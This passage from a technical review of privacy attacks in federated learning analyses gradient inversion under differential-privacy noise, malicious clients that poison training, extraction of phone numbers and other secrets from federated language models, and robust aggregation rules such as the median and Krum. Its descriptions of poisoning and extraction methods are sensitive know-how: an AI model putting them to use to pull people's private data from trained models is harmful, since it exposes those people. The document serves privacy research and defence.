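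If the attacker's whole view satisfied ε = 1 for the target image, the attack would produce a similar picture at least 37% as often from training data without that image (ignoring δ). The surviving features would then mostly reflect what the attacker could have obtained without that image, such as the general look of the class. Otherwise, the stated ε did not cover everything the attacker saw. The paper doesn't show which is the case, because it doesn't state the noise multiplier, the protected unit, or who added the noise.

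### What clipping and noise do to an amplified gradient

The 2023 argument doesn't account for clipping happening after the honest client computes its update on the poisoned model. However large the poisoning makes that update, clipping limits its length to C, so the noise doesn't have to grow.

Suppose user-level clipping uses C = 1, and poisoning gives the victim's update a length of 20, while the updates of 39 other honest clients each have length 0.05. Clipping shortens the victim's update to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. Before clipping, the victim's update was at least ten times as long as the sum of the others. After clipping, the others could outweigh it if they all pointed the same way, but if their directions are unrelated, their sum has a length of only about 0.3 and the victim's update still dominates. Since the attack compares directions and ignores lengths, clipping alone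 may not stop it.

The noise has a much larger effect. In the sum of the updates, its total length across d weights is about

zC · √d

For z = 1 and a model with a million weights, this is 1,000, while the victim's signal has length at most 1.

Gradient inversion fails under these conditions. Even if the attacker could subtract all the other clients' updates, the remainder would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.001 with the victim's true gradient, where 1 means the same direction. For an unrelated image's gradient, the similarity is zero on average but typically varies by 0.001 either way. A search through countless possible images will therefore find many that happen to match the noise better than the real one does.

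Amplification still gives the attacker some help. The target image may account for only a small part of the length of an ordinary update from 32 images, but on the poisoned model it accounts for nearly all of the update's length, so its influence rises towards the limit C. This moves the actual leakage closer to the maximum that ε allows, as with the poisoned copies in the work of Tramèr and colleagues.

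An attacker may also know that the signal is concentrated in certain weights. If it falls entirely within 10,000 of them, the attacker can ignore the rest, but the noise in those 10,000 has length 100, which is still a hundred times the length of the signal.

### Testing a known candidate

Sometimes the attacker already has a copy of a record and only wants to know whether another client trained on it. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) studies attacks in which malicious clients poison the training to find this out. Detecting a known record is much easier than reconstructing an unknown one, because the attacker can compute the record's gradient and look for a signal in that one direction. The noise in a single direction has a standard deviation of only zC, however many weights the model has.

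Suppose the victim takes part in T rounds, and in each of them the candidate accounts for almost all of its clipped update. If the attacker scores the candidate as Hayes and colleagues did, adding up its match with the noised sum from every round, the signal grows to T·C, while the noise, which is independent in each round, grows only to zC·√T. Their ratio is

√T / z

After 100 rounds at z = 1, the signal is ten standard deviations above zero, so the attacker can be almost certain. This assumes that the other clients' updates have little in common with the candidate's gradient.

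Repetition also helps an attacker who wants the whole gradient, but this attacker starts with a much lower signal-to-noise ratio. If the gradient kept the same direction for 100 rounds, the accumulated signal would have length 100 and the accumulated noise 10,000. The two lengths would be equal only after a million rounds.

Between these two cases is an attacker with a list of m candidates. The highest score among the wrong ones is about √(2 · ln m) standard deviations, if their gradients are unrelated. The true candidate stands out once √T/z exceeds this, so the attacker needs about

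T = 2z² · ln m

rounds. At z = 1, this gives:

| What the attacker has to choose from | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 10 photographs | 5 |
| 10,000 four-digit PINs | 18 |
| One billion nine-digit numbers | 41 |
| Every possible colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels | 34,000 |

The last figure is below a million because a small picture has only 3,072 unknown values, far fewer than the gradient has. But no attacker could score every possible picture, so gradient inversion has to search for the right one despite the noise. The number of rounds needed in theory would be lower for real photographs, which are less varied than arbitrary pixels, and lower still if the attacker accepts a rough likeness.

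This is consistent with the guarantee, because at z = 1, 100 rounds without random sampling give a total ε of about 98, which guarantees almost no privacy. To keep the total at ε = 8 over 100 rounds, the server needs z ≈ 6.9. The candidate's signal is then about 1.4 standard deviations above zero, and an attacker who accepts false alarms for 0.1% of absent records would detect about 5% of those that are present.

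### Record-level clipping and weak noise

Record-level clipping doesn't limit the sum of a client's gradients. If a hospital uses 50 scans of the target disease in one round, each scan may contribute a gradient of length C on the poisoned model, and the component these gradients share can add up to as much as 50C. At z = 1, an attacker who measures the update in that shared direction can see a signal of up to 50 standard deviations after a single round. User-level clipping with the same C would have limited the combined signal from all 50 scans to one standard deviation.

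With enough scans, the attacker no longer needs to know the direction of their shared signal. For a total record-level ε of 8 and a million weights, the signal is as large as the entire noise vector once the hospital uses about 700 such scans in every round, however many rounds there are. Inverting the signal would give a picture of what the scans have in common, while the privacy guarantee for each scan would still hold.

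Weak noise exposes single images as well. At z = 0.001, the noise across a million weights has length 1, the same as the victim's clipped update, so inversion may work after one round, but ε is above 500,000. At z = 0.01, the noise is ten times as long as the update, and an attacker would need about 100 rounds with a steady gradient for the signal to match the noise. Even one round at that level has an ε of about 5,500. Successful reconstruction at these noise levels therefore doesn't show that differential privacy fails at ε = 8.

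## When noise slows training and reconstruction gets easier

Yue and colleagues argue that noise can also help the attacker. Gradient inversion works best on barely trained models, and noise slows training, so clients that add noise to protect their images may keep the model in the state where updates reveal the most. In the paper's tests with local differential privacy, reconstruction error early in training was lower when clients added more noise. The result is compatible with the privacy guarantee, but the evidence that noise helped the attacker is weak.

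### One client against an honest server

The attacker is a single client acting alone. The server is honest, and the other clients may add local noise before they upload their updates. The attacker knows the model, the number of clients and the batch size, but has no access to other clients' data or updates. The attacker may rejoin under another identity if the server excludes it.

In each round, the attacker computes the global update and searches for images whose gradients would reproduce it. Instead of adjusting pixels, it adjusts short codes that a pretrained autoencoder turns into images. Because it doesn't know how the server combines the updates, it tries several possibilities. It then uploads a poisoned update. Yue and colleagues tested three kinds of poisoning: reversing the sign of the attacker's gradient, sending random numbers, and a backdoor attack, in which the attacker trains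 on wrongly labelled images that contain an artificial pixel pattern.

Wei and colleagues used poisoning to make one class stand out, whereas here it is meant to slow training as a whole. With no defence, sign reversal cut final accuracy from 81.4% to 48.1% on MNIST and from 72.5% to 46.7% on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of ten kinds of clothing in the same format. All three kinds of poisoning gave lower reconstruction errors than merely observing, and sign reversal usually gave the lowest.

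Well-trained models usually leak less, but *Combining Stochastic Defenses to Resist Gradient Inversion* (2022) cites successful attacks on a deep network after many rounds of training, even with batches of 100 images. The new claim is that privacy noise can strengthen the attack by slowing training.

### What the theorem bounds

Yue and colleagues support this claim with a theorem about the attacker's error, measured as the root mean square error (RMSE) over all pixels. Apart from constant factors, the error in round k is at most

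a_k · √(f(w_0) − f(w_{k+1})) + b_k · σ + e_0

f is the model's loss on the training data, so the first term grows as training progresses. The second term grows with σ, another name for the noise multiplier z. The last term, e_0, is the attack's error on the first update. The factor a_k grows with the square root of k, and b_k grows with k.

The proof has three steps:

1. Start from the attack's error on the first update, e_0.
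2. Assume that a small change in the update causes at most a proportionally small change in the reconstructed images. The error in round k can then exceed e_0 only in proportion to how far the update has moved since the first round.
3. Limit that movement using the fall in the loss and the amount of noise.

More noise increases the second term, but it also makes the loss fall more slowly, which reduces the first. Yue and colleagues conclude that adding noise may not always be better than using no defence.

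The theorem doesn't prove that noise helps the attacker, because it gives only an upper limit on the error. Noise could lower that limit from 0.6 to 0.5 while the actual error rises from 0.3 to 0.4. A proof that noise helps would have to show that the error without noise is always above some value, and that the error with noise is below it.

The bound doesn't even fall in the conditions of their experiment. Using the constants from the proof, noise lowers the bound only if it reduces the square root of the fall in the loss by more than

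σ · C · √(k · η · d) / (√M · B)

where d is the number of weights, M the number of clients and B the batch size. The experiment used C = 4, η = 0.01, M = 10, B = 100 and LeNet-5, a small image network with about 60,000 weights. With these values, the expression is about 0.31 · σ · √k. An untrained classifier with ten classes has a loss of about 2.3, and the loss can't fall below zero, so the square root can shrink by at most about 1.5. At σ = 7, noise therefore raises the bound in every round, and at σ = 3 it does so from about the third round on. The theorem assumes one local step per round and the experiment used five, but the calculation gives no reason to expect that noise would help.

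The proof also assumes that e_0 depends only on the starting model, the data and the attack. Under local privacy, the first update already contains noise, so e_0 depends on σ too. The assumption in the second step is doubtful for neural networks, where very different sets of images can produce almost the same update.

Yue and colleagues add a second limit on reconstruction error that holds for any attack. It assumes that the true and reconstructed images have equal length when treated as vectors. The limit is twice the error of guessing a completely black picture, so an attack can stay within it without revealing anything.

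An upper bound on reconstruction error is more informative when it comes from an explicit attack and approaches zero. *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* (2024) analyses an attack whose error bound shrinks as the network gets wider, and proves that clipping without noise leaves this bound unchanged, so data can still leak despite clipping.

### The test with local noise

The main evidence comes from experiments with ten clients, all of which took part in every round. The clients held very uneven shares of the ten classes. Each client took five local steps per round on batches of 100 images, clipped each image's gradient to C = 4, and added noise with σ = 3, 5 or 7. This gave record-level budgets of about ε = 3.3, 1.7 and 1.2 at δ = 0.00001. The results are averages over five runs.

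During the first 20 rounds, reconstruction error was lower with noise than with no defence, and it was lower still at higher noise levels. In later rounds, strong noise hindered the attack. Combining noise with backdoor poisoning lowered the error further in some cases, most clearly on MNIST at σ = 7.

The final accuracy of the model was:

| Dataset and attacker | No noise | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 7 |
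|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, observing only | 80.9% | 79.6% | 78.3% | 77.8% |
| MNIST, backdoor | 68.2% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 63.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, observing only | 73.4% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 59.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, backdoor | 58.9% | 58.2% | 31.0% | 16.5% |

On Fashion-MNIST, backdoor poisoning and strong noise together left the model's accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. On MNIST, the strongest noise lowered accuracy by only three to five percentage points. Sign reversal alone had lowered it by 33 points, so an attacker who wants an undertrained model can get one without the noise.

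Differences of a few points may also be due to chance. The paper's four accuracy tables list 57.3%, 68.2%, 69.4% and 67.3% for the undefended model under backdoor poisoning on MNIST.

Yue and colleagues found similar reversals when the server used robust aggregation, alone or combined with noise. They measured these reversals the same way, so the doubts about pixel error apply here too.

### Errors close to those of a blind guess

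To interpret a reconstruction error, we need to know how well someone could do without seeing any update. Hayes and colleagues therefore compared their errors with two reference values. An error below the average distance between an image and its nearest neighbour in the dataset indicates a near-perfect reconstruction, while an error near or above the average distance between two vectors of random numbers indicates a poor one. Yue and colleagues give no such comparison.

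The simplest blind guess is a plain grey rectangle with the average brightness of the dataset. Its RMSE equals the standard deviation of the pixels, which *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (2026), a paper on another subject that uses the same datasets, lists for pixel values from 0 to 1. The attack's errors in tests without noise were close to this:

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
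|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 0.308 | 0.353 |
| Older inversion attack, first round | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| New attack, first round | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| New attack, after ten rounds, observing only | 0.291 | 0.392 |
| New attack, after ten rounds, with backdoor | 0.278 | 0.388 |

The last two rows use the experiment's default method of setting the initial weights. With this method, the attack did worse than the grey rectangle on Fashion-MNIST. The best results with any initial weights were 0.247 on MNIST and 0.323 on Fashion-MNIST, which are 20% and 8% better than grey. These gaps would be smaller against a better blind guess, such as the average of many digit images, which has a lower error than plain grey because pixels near the edge are almost always black.

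This comparison assumes that Yue and colleagues also measured pixels from 0 to 1, which the paper doesn't state. If they had rescaled the pixels to a standard deviation of 1, the grey rectangle would have an error of 1.0, and an error of 0.29 would be excellent. But one global update contains only about 60,000 numbers for up to 5,000 images, so close copies of all of them are very unlikely.

Pixel error can also fall when an attack learns nothing more. Suppose an attack produces pictures that have the right average brightness but are otherwise unrelated to the true images. Its error is then

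√(s_true² + s_guess²)

where s_true and s_guess are the standard deviations of the pixels in the true and the guessed pictures. If the guesses have the same contrast as MNIST digits, the error is 0.436. If they have half the contrast, it is 0.344, and if they are plain grey, it is 0.308. Fading to grey thus reduces the error by 29% without revealing anything about anyone. The improvement that Yue and colleagues attribute to misused defences is 10–15%. Strong noise may simply have made the attack's output blurrier or more generic, and the RMSE alone can't rule this out.

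The paper shows digits and clothes with recognisable shapes, reconstructed from the first round of training without noise. However, an autoencoder trained on similar pictures tends to produce such shapes from almost any code, and the paper doesn't specify the autoencoder's training data. One could find out how much the updates contributed by running the same attack on random numbers instead of an update and comparing the results.

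Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, compared such measures with human judgement. Five people looked at each reconstruction and decided whether they could recognise what it showed. The researchers ranked 14 image classifiers by how much their gradients leaked, once by these judgements and once by each automatic measure. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement with the human ranking was 0.29 for SSIM and 0.40 for LPIPS. In one example, a reconstruction that nobody recognised scored better on four measures, including pixel error, than one that people recognised.

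Human recognition is also a limited measure of leakage, because for some of the datasets people only had to name the kind of object in the picture. A generic shoe would pass this test even if it resembled no shoe in the training data. To measure a leak about one client's image, a study has to compare the reconstruction with what the attacker could have produced without that image.

### How more noise can go with more leakage

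Although these experiments don't establish the effect, stronger noise could in principle lead to more leakage without violating differential privacy.

Noise can't make reconstruction easier as long as the model stays the same. An attacker who has an update without noise can always add noise and run any attack that works on noised updates, so the best attack on the clean update is at least as good as the best attack on the noised one. If a particular attack does better with noise, it was making poor use of the clean update.

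Noise can help the best attacker only by changing the later models on which clients compute their gradients. Consider one image in one local step, and let g be its gradient before clipping. In the direction of g, the ratio of signal to noise in the client's upload is

min(‖g‖, C) / (σ · C)

The ratio of the clipped gradient's length to the noise's standard deviation, σC, can never exceed 1/σ. The privacy accounting assumes that it always reaches that limit, but in practice it may be much lower. With a clipping threshold of C = 4, σ = 3 and a well-trained model, the gradient might have length 1, which gives a ratio of 0.08. With the same threshold, σ = 7 and a barely trained model, the gradient might have length 4 or more, which gives a ratio of 0.14. Both systems keep their guarantees, but the image leaks more under the stronger noise, even though the limit has fallen from 0.33 to 0.14.

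For σ = 7 to leak more than σ = 3 in this way, the gradients under the weaker noise must have shrunk below 3/7 of the clipping bound. This usually takes a lot of training, so the effect should appear late. Yue and colleagues observed the opposite order, with lower errors early and higher errors later. Noise cannot yet have slowed training in the first round, and 20 rounds amount to only 100 local steps per client. A generic or blurry output from the attack would explain the early results more easily than undertraining does.

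The noise in these experiments was also large compared with what any one image could contribute. Averaging over ten clients, each with its own noise, further lowers the ratio of an image's contribution to the noise. For an image that a client uses in one step, the ratio is at most about 0.11 at σ = 3 and 0.05 at σ = 7. Over all 60,000 weights and five steps, the noise in the global update has a total length of about 21 at σ = 3 and 48 at σ = 7. The combined signal from all the images could reach 20 only if every gradient were at the clipping limit and pointed the same way. Whatever the attack recovered at σ = 7 was probably something that many images share, which record-level noise does not protect.

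Suppose that at ε = 1.2 the attack comes within a certain distance of a target image in 30% of runs. If we ignore δ, differential privacy guarantees that the attack would come equally close in at least 9% of runs if the client had never used that image. The attack can therefore have a low average error under this guarantee, as long as the error would also be fairly low without the image.

### Other attacks on noised updates

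Most other studies of reconstruction under noise give the attacker one client's upload, which a malicious client never sees. In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022), the attacker is the server, and adding Gaussian noise to the clients' updates made its reconstructions worse but also lowered the model's accuracy.

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues attacked intercepted gradients and recovered a recognisable MNIST digit without protection, but only noise against DP-SGD at a budget such as ε = 8. They chose starting weights that favoured the attacker by making the attack stable, because it often failed otherwise. The test used single gradients rather than a long series of rounds, so it could not show whether slower training affects reconstruction.

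They also tested a variant that its designers present as a form of differential privacy. It adds a penalty to the loss instead of adding random noise, and the reconstruction was practically identical to the one without protection. They gave the penalty a weight of only 0.0001, so it hardly changed the gradient. Whatever the weight, a client that adds no randomness to its gradient has no meaningful differential privacy guarantee, because an attacker can calculate exactly what gradient each candidate image would produce. This result is therefore not evidence against methods that do add noise.

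In *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) assume the attacker has a leaked gradient containing Gaussian noise. Their attack uses a diffusion model's ability to remove noise to reconstruct better images than earlier attacks did, and it needs no prior knowledge of the kind of data the client holds. Their theoretical error bounds still depend on the amount of noise.

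*Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (2025) presents the most direct challenge to local noise. In its attack, a malicious server alters the model it sends to one victim so that the victim's gradient carries more information about the victim's images. Earlier attacks of this type also made the gradient longer, so clipping shrank it more and the noise obscured what remained. The new attack puts the information into a shorter gradient, then removes noise from the reconstructed images. In the paper's tests, only this attack recovered training images under local differential privacy, and it barely affected the model's accuracy.

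A malicious client could not carry out this attack if the server were honest, because the client can neither send the victim a specially altered model nor see the victim's individual upload.

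## Extracting secrets from federated language models

A malicious client can try to extract secrets from a language model without inverting a gradient. It can prompt the model with words that usually come before a secret, such as "you can reach me on", and see whether the model continues with somebody's real phone number. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) describes attacks that recovered hundreds of training passages from GPT-2, including some that occurred in only one document. In federated learning, every client receives the model and can try to extract other clients' text in the same way.

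### Why the string has to be exact

Text attacks have less room for error than image attacks, because a blurred face may still identify someone, but a phone number with one wrong digit belongs to somebody else. Even a fluent reconstruction can therefore be worthless. In *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*, Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier attack that rebuilds sentences from gradients. It produced sentences that looked very much like the training text, but none contained the secrets the researchers had planted. Some contained valid phone numbers that had never been planted, which the model had probably made up.

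It is also easier to judge whether a text attack has succeeded. An attacker with three tries has a three in ten billion chance of guessing a random ten-digit number, so a correct guess almost certainly came from the training data. This doesn't apply to short or predictable secrets. For example, one of the artificial secrets (canaries) in the same work is a blood-sugar reading of 6.2%, and such a reading has only a few dozen plausible values.

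### Finding the rounds in which a victim took part

Rashid and colleagues simulated 100 clients that together fine-tuned a pretrained language model, or trained it further, on their own text. The server picked 20 clients at random in each of 700 rounds. Between one and ten of the clients were victims with sensitive text. The researchers used Gemma and GPT-2, which predict the next word, and BERT, which fills in missing words. They planted 200 handmade canaries (phone numbers, card numbers, and email and postal addresses) in Wikipedia articles, and picked out 125 real sensitive passages from the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company.

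The attacker is another client that knows the harmless opening of each sentence, for example because banks and clinics use standard templates, and wants the secret that follows. Rephrasing the opening made the attack less successful, but the attack still worked when the meaning stayed close to the original.

The attack exploits two properties of language models. They gradually forget: a victim's secrets were easiest to extract right after a round in which the victim took part, and became harder to extract until its next one. Unusual text also changes the weights differently from ordinary English. Ordinary sentences changed all layers of GPT-2 about equally, while phone numbers and passwords mainly changed parts of the last few layers. In principle, the attack has three steps:

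1. Spot the rounds in which a victim took part. The attacker fine-tunes one copy of the public model on ordinary sentences and another on ordinary sentences plus invented secrets, and checks which pattern of weight changes each global model resembles.
2. Keep the models from those rounds instead of relying on the final one.
3. Strengthen what they have memorised, by pushing the weights in the affected layers further in the direction in which unusual text had already moved them.

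The attacker can do all this without disturbing training. It can also mix the strengthened weights into its own updates so that later global models retain the secrets longer.

The first step found 86–94% of the rounds in which victims took part, and 77–82% of the rounds it flagged were correct. This is a strong result for a single victim, who takes part in only about 20% of rounds. The result is weak for ten victims because, if the server picks 20 of 100 clients at random, at least one victim takes part in about 90% of rounds. Flagging every round would therefore be correct about 90% of the time, compared with 77–79% for this method.

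Finding out when a victim takes part in training also weakens the privacy benefit of random sampling. But the researchers tested this step on models trained without noise. User-level differential privacy would limit how well anyone can detect that a client took part, while record-level privacy doesn't guarantee this for a client with many sensitive records.

### How many canaries came out

The attack counts as successful if any of the model's three highest-scoring continuations contains the exact secret. In one example, the first continuation had two wrong digits in a 16-digit card number, and the second was correct. The numbers of canaries recovered, out of 200, were:

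| What the attacker did | Gemma | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened stored models after training | 125 | 111 | 88 |
| Also altered its own updates during training | 137 | 124 | 95 |
| Did both with the server's help | 142 | 139 | 110 |

A client acting alone recovered up to 137 canaries, or 69%. The paper's abstract reports 71%, which corresponds to the 142 canaries in the last row. To reach that figure, the server must tell the attacker when the victim takes part and give the attacker the victim's individual updates. On Gemma, the server's help added only five canaries.

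Models from the rounds in which victims participated leaked more canaries than the final model, even before the attacker strengthened those earlier models. With Gemma and GPT-2, strengthening them after training improved the results by a further 15–18%. Protecting only the final model would therefore leave much of this leakage unaddressed.

Rashid and colleagues planted canaries once, 10 times or 50 times, and found that the number recovered rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies. They don't state how many copies they used for the results in the table, so the recovery rate of 137 out of 200 may not apply to secrets that somebody typed only once.

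### What the defences left

The researchers then tested defences on the Enron emails. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower value is better.

| Defence | Secrets recovered, out of 125 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 62.4 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 46 | 74.8 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 29 | 87.7 |
| Scrubbing | 41 | 55.3 |
| Neuron editing | 38 | 68.3 |
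| Scrubbing and ε = 8 | 29 | 78.2 |
| Scrubbing and neuron editing | 29 | 69.5 |
| Homomorphic encryption | 64 | 67.3 |

Homomorphic encryption barely helped, because the clients still decrypted the new global model. The researchers attribute the small drop, from 67 to 64, to rounding errors in the encrypted arithmetic. A scheme that keeps the model encrypted throughout training would also stop clients from seeing the intermediate models, but nobody has yet run one on a large language model.

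Scrubbing replaces sensitive strings with a placeholder before training. The researchers' search patterns for finding these strings caught the sensitive parts of only about 47% of the passages. Neuron editing identifies the neurons that contribute most to reproducing private text and slightly reduces their activity. An earlier version switched those neurons off completely, which badly damaged the model.

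Rashid and colleagues recommend scrubbing, removing duplicates and neuron editing. In their tests, scrubbing and neuron editing together left as many secrets exposed as differential privacy at ε = 2 but gave much better predictions. However, scrubbing protects only the secrets it detects, and neuron editing has no guarantee against an attacker who uses a different method.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement under differential privacy came from the noise. The rise in perplexity shows that the models learned less overall, and a model that has learned less usually memorises less. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) separates the two effects in small language models for teams that respond to cyberattacks. Most of the drop in memorisation came from making an eighth as many updates to the model, which would have helped without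 any noise. The noise provided the formal guarantee but reduced memorisation only marginally further.

### How 29 secrets could come out at ε = 2

Whether recovering 29 of 125 secrets at ε = 2 is a failure of differential privacy depends on what the ε covered, how often the secrets occurred, and how easy they were to guess.

Each client ran DP-SGD on its own data, so the privacy guarantee applied to individual training records. About 29% of the Enron secrets occur in two records, 18% in three and 7% in four or more. A secret that occurs in k records has an effective privacy budget of 2k, which is 6 for a secret in three records.

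Repetition makes secrets easier to extract in other experiments too. In *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026), more copies of a canary led to more memorisation under every training method except the two variants of the paper's own defence. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) recommends testing directly how extraction depends on the number of copies, in addition to overall privacy measures. Each client can remove its own duplicates but can't see copies on other devices. *Deduplication-while-Training* (2026) proposes a way to remove duplicates across clients while preserving their privacy.

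Still, repetition can't explain the result if ε = 2 covered the whole training and the secrets were random numbers. With three tries at a ten-digit phone number, the attacker's chance of success is at most

3 · e^(2k) / 10^10

if we ignore δ. That is about two in a billion for one copy and less than one in a million for four. Only about nine of the 125 secrets occurred four times or more, so at least 20 of the 29 recovered secrets had no more than three copies.

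The privacy budget may not have covered the whole training. Rashid and colleagues don't explain how they added up the privacy loss over rounds. With 20 of 100 clients in each of 700 rounds, a client takes part about 140 times. If ε = 2 applied to each round separately, the total would be about 34 at δ = 0.00001, and the simple ceiling would no longer limit the guessing of a ten-digit number. Treating each round as a single release with Gaussian noise gives a sharper ceiling of about 17% for a number that occurs once, but no effective limit for a number that occurs twice. Accounting by round, combined with duplicates, could explain all 29 secrets.

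Some secrets may also have been easy to guess. Suppose the attack would find a postal address 2% of the time even if the model had never trained on it, because the street and town are well known. At ε = 2, training on one copy of the address could raise that rate to at most 15%, while with two copies the guarantee no longer limits it. Duplicates and guessable secrets together could produce many successes without violating the guarantee.

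*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) shows how misleading such successes can be. At ε = 4, guessing without using memorised data reproduced 32% of the canaries with less than about 9 bits of uncertainty (some 550 equally likely values) and none of the 39 with more. The paper also fine-tuned Pythia, a 410-million-parameter language model, at privacy budgets from 0.05 to 16 with up to eight copies of each canary. It found no measurable memorisation and extracted no canaries from the model in any of the 28 settings. These models were not federated, but the contrast with 29 recovered secrets at ε = 2 is another reason to suspect the accounting or the choice of secrets.

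The secrets may also have been in the models' pretraining data. The Enron emails have been available to download since 2004, and differential privacy during fine-tuning does not protect data that the model learned earlier. Rashid and colleagues wrote their canaries by hand to avoid this problem, but they do not report checking whether the original model could already produce the secrets from the emails. A simple check would be to give it the same prompts and count how many secrets it produces.

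The attack still recovered 29 real secrets from models trained with a stated record-level privacy budget of 2. This result doesn't show that the noise failed to deliver its guarantee, or that all 29 secrets leaked from other clients during federated training. The handmade canaries are better evidence that secrets can leak between clients, but the published counts for them come from training without noise.

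### Personal data from other clients

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a fine-tuned model with the original in *Simple Yet Effective*. Their attacker is one of five courts that fine-tune a model together on Chinese legal documents. It follows the protocol and only reads the global model. It takes the phrases that come just before names, addresses and birthdays in its own case files and uses them as prompts. It doesn't need to know anything about a particular person in another court's files.

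The victim court held 8,870 pieces of personal data that the attacker did not have. The attack found between 20% and 31% of them, depending on the model, using 71,006 phrases and 15 outputs for each. With three million phrases, and so about 45 million outputs, it found up to 56.6%. An output counted as a success if it began with any of the 8,870 items. With so many outputs, a model that has learned common names and the format of dates will produce some of these items by chance.

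Much of this data evidently didn't come from the federated training. When the researchers masked the personal data and trained again, the number of items recovered from one model fell only from 2,034 to 2,017. They attribute this to incomplete labelling and to legal documents that the models had already seen in pretraining. Similarly, Baichuan2, a Chinese language model, produced 2,566 of the victim's items before fine-tuning and 2,568 after it, with 2,161 items appearing both times.

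Hu and colleagues take the 407 new items as evidence that the model memorised data during fine-tuning. But the model also stopped producing 405 items that the original model had produced, and since the outputs are random samples, chance could explain much of this change. Another model, Qwen1, gained 682 items and lost 518, which is somewhat better evidence of a leak. The researchers also tested two models that they believed had not been pretrained on Chinese legal documents, and recovered 23% and 26% after one round. This makes earlier exposure a less likely explanation, but it doesn't make lucky guesses any less likely.

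Ordinary text leaks between clients much less often. Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, prompted a jointly trained model with the beginnings of one client's texts and used a plagiarism detector to look for another client's text in the output. They counted paraphrases and similar ideas as well as exact copies. The rates between clients were:

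| Task | Prompts that produced another client's text | Prompts that produced the same client's text |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.05% | 0.34% |
| Dialogue | 1.45% | 1.53% |
| Answering questions | 0.81% | 1.45% |
| Classification | 0% | 0% |

The detector found no matches for classification because the model's answers were too short. Federated training did not clearly reduce memorisation compared with training on all the data in one place. Memorisation was lower for summaries but higher for dialogue and questions. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) also concludes that keeping data on separate devices isn't enough to protect it, and reports that the defences it tested reduced leakage somewhat but made the models worse.

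Low extraction rates for ordinary text don't measure the risk from a client that poisons the training to bring out a particular kind of secret. Al Mamun and colleagues developed an attack that raises the model's error on numbers similar to the secret. They also tested it in a federation of ten clients, where one malicious client targeted 100 secrets held by the others. Without poisoning, at most 7% of the secrets had a better than even chance of appearing when the attacker prompted the model. After 80 rounds with poisoning, 83–100% did across nine language models, while the models' scores on general tests hardly changed.

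This is much stronger evidence of a leak than the court experiment, because a model has almost no chance of guessing a nine-digit number. But the attacker had the advantage of making up a tenth of a small federation and supplying 100 poisoned examples for every secret. The clients also added no noise, and the researchers tested differential privacy separately, without a federation.

### Exact sentences from a single update

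A client can also recover text directly from the global update. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) did this with a curious client that needs only the models from before and after one round. Like the earlier attacks on images, the attack uses the other clients' average gradient.

In many language models, the clients' averaged gradient reveals which words they used. The attacker builds candidate sentences from those words, guided by the gradient and by what sounds like natural language. For each candidate, the attacker computes the gradient it would have produced and checks whether several of its words left a matching trace in the average. If they did, the attacker subtracts that sentence's gradient, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find, and searches again.

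With four other clients and 32 short film reviews from each, the attack recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word and produced no false ones. The first pass found 51 and later passes found 49 more. On Enron emails, it recovered 123 of 128. Attackers trying to reconstruct images can rarely be this certain that a result is correct. The attack worked best on one family of model designs. It recovered only 41–43% of the sentences when the update combined 512 of them, and almost nothing from much larger groups.

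With clipping, the attack still recovered 100 sentences, because it too ignores a gradient's overall length. Adding Gaussian noise reduced that number to zero at every noise level tested. The noise changes the weights for every word in the vocabulary, so the attacker can no longer simply read off which words the clients used. It also disturbs the precise match that confirms a sentence.

This is encouraging for noise as a defence, but it doesn't show how little noise would be enough. The attack relies on nearly exact gradients, and the researchers didn't adapt it to noisy ones. An attacker who already has a short list of possible sentences could instead score each one against the noisy updates from many rounds, as an attacker can with candidate photographs.

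## Filtering and limiting hostile updates

Noise limits what honest clients reveal, but a server can also filter or limit what a malicious client sends. The fake class of Hitaj and colleagues, the amplified gradients of Wei and colleagues and the poisoned numbers of Al Mamun and colleagues only have an effect if they reach the global model. Robust aggregation rules are designed to exclude such updates, and cryptographic checks limit their size. Neither protects against a curious client, which sends nothing hostile.

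### Three rules applied to five updates

Suppose five clients each send an update for a single weight: 2, 4, 5, 8 and 31. The first four clients are honest, and their updates average 4.75. The fifth is hostile, and its update raises the average of all five to 10. It could have moved the average to any value, such as −10 by sending −69. *GuardFed* (2025), a proposed defense against poisoning, cites the result that no linear combination of updates can tolerate even one hostile client.

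The median is the simplest alternative. The server sorts the updates and takes the middle one, which is 5. Whatever the hostile client sends, the median stays between 4 and 5. In a real model, the server takes the median separately for every weight.

Krum selects the update that lies closest to its neighbours. With M clients, of which A may be hostile, the server scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its M − A − 2 nearest neighbours. Here that means two neighbours:

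| Update | Nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 and 5 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| 4 | 5 and 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 5 | 4 and 2 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| 8 | 5 and 4 | 9 + 16 = 25 |
| 31 | 8 and 5 | 529 + 676 = 1,205 |

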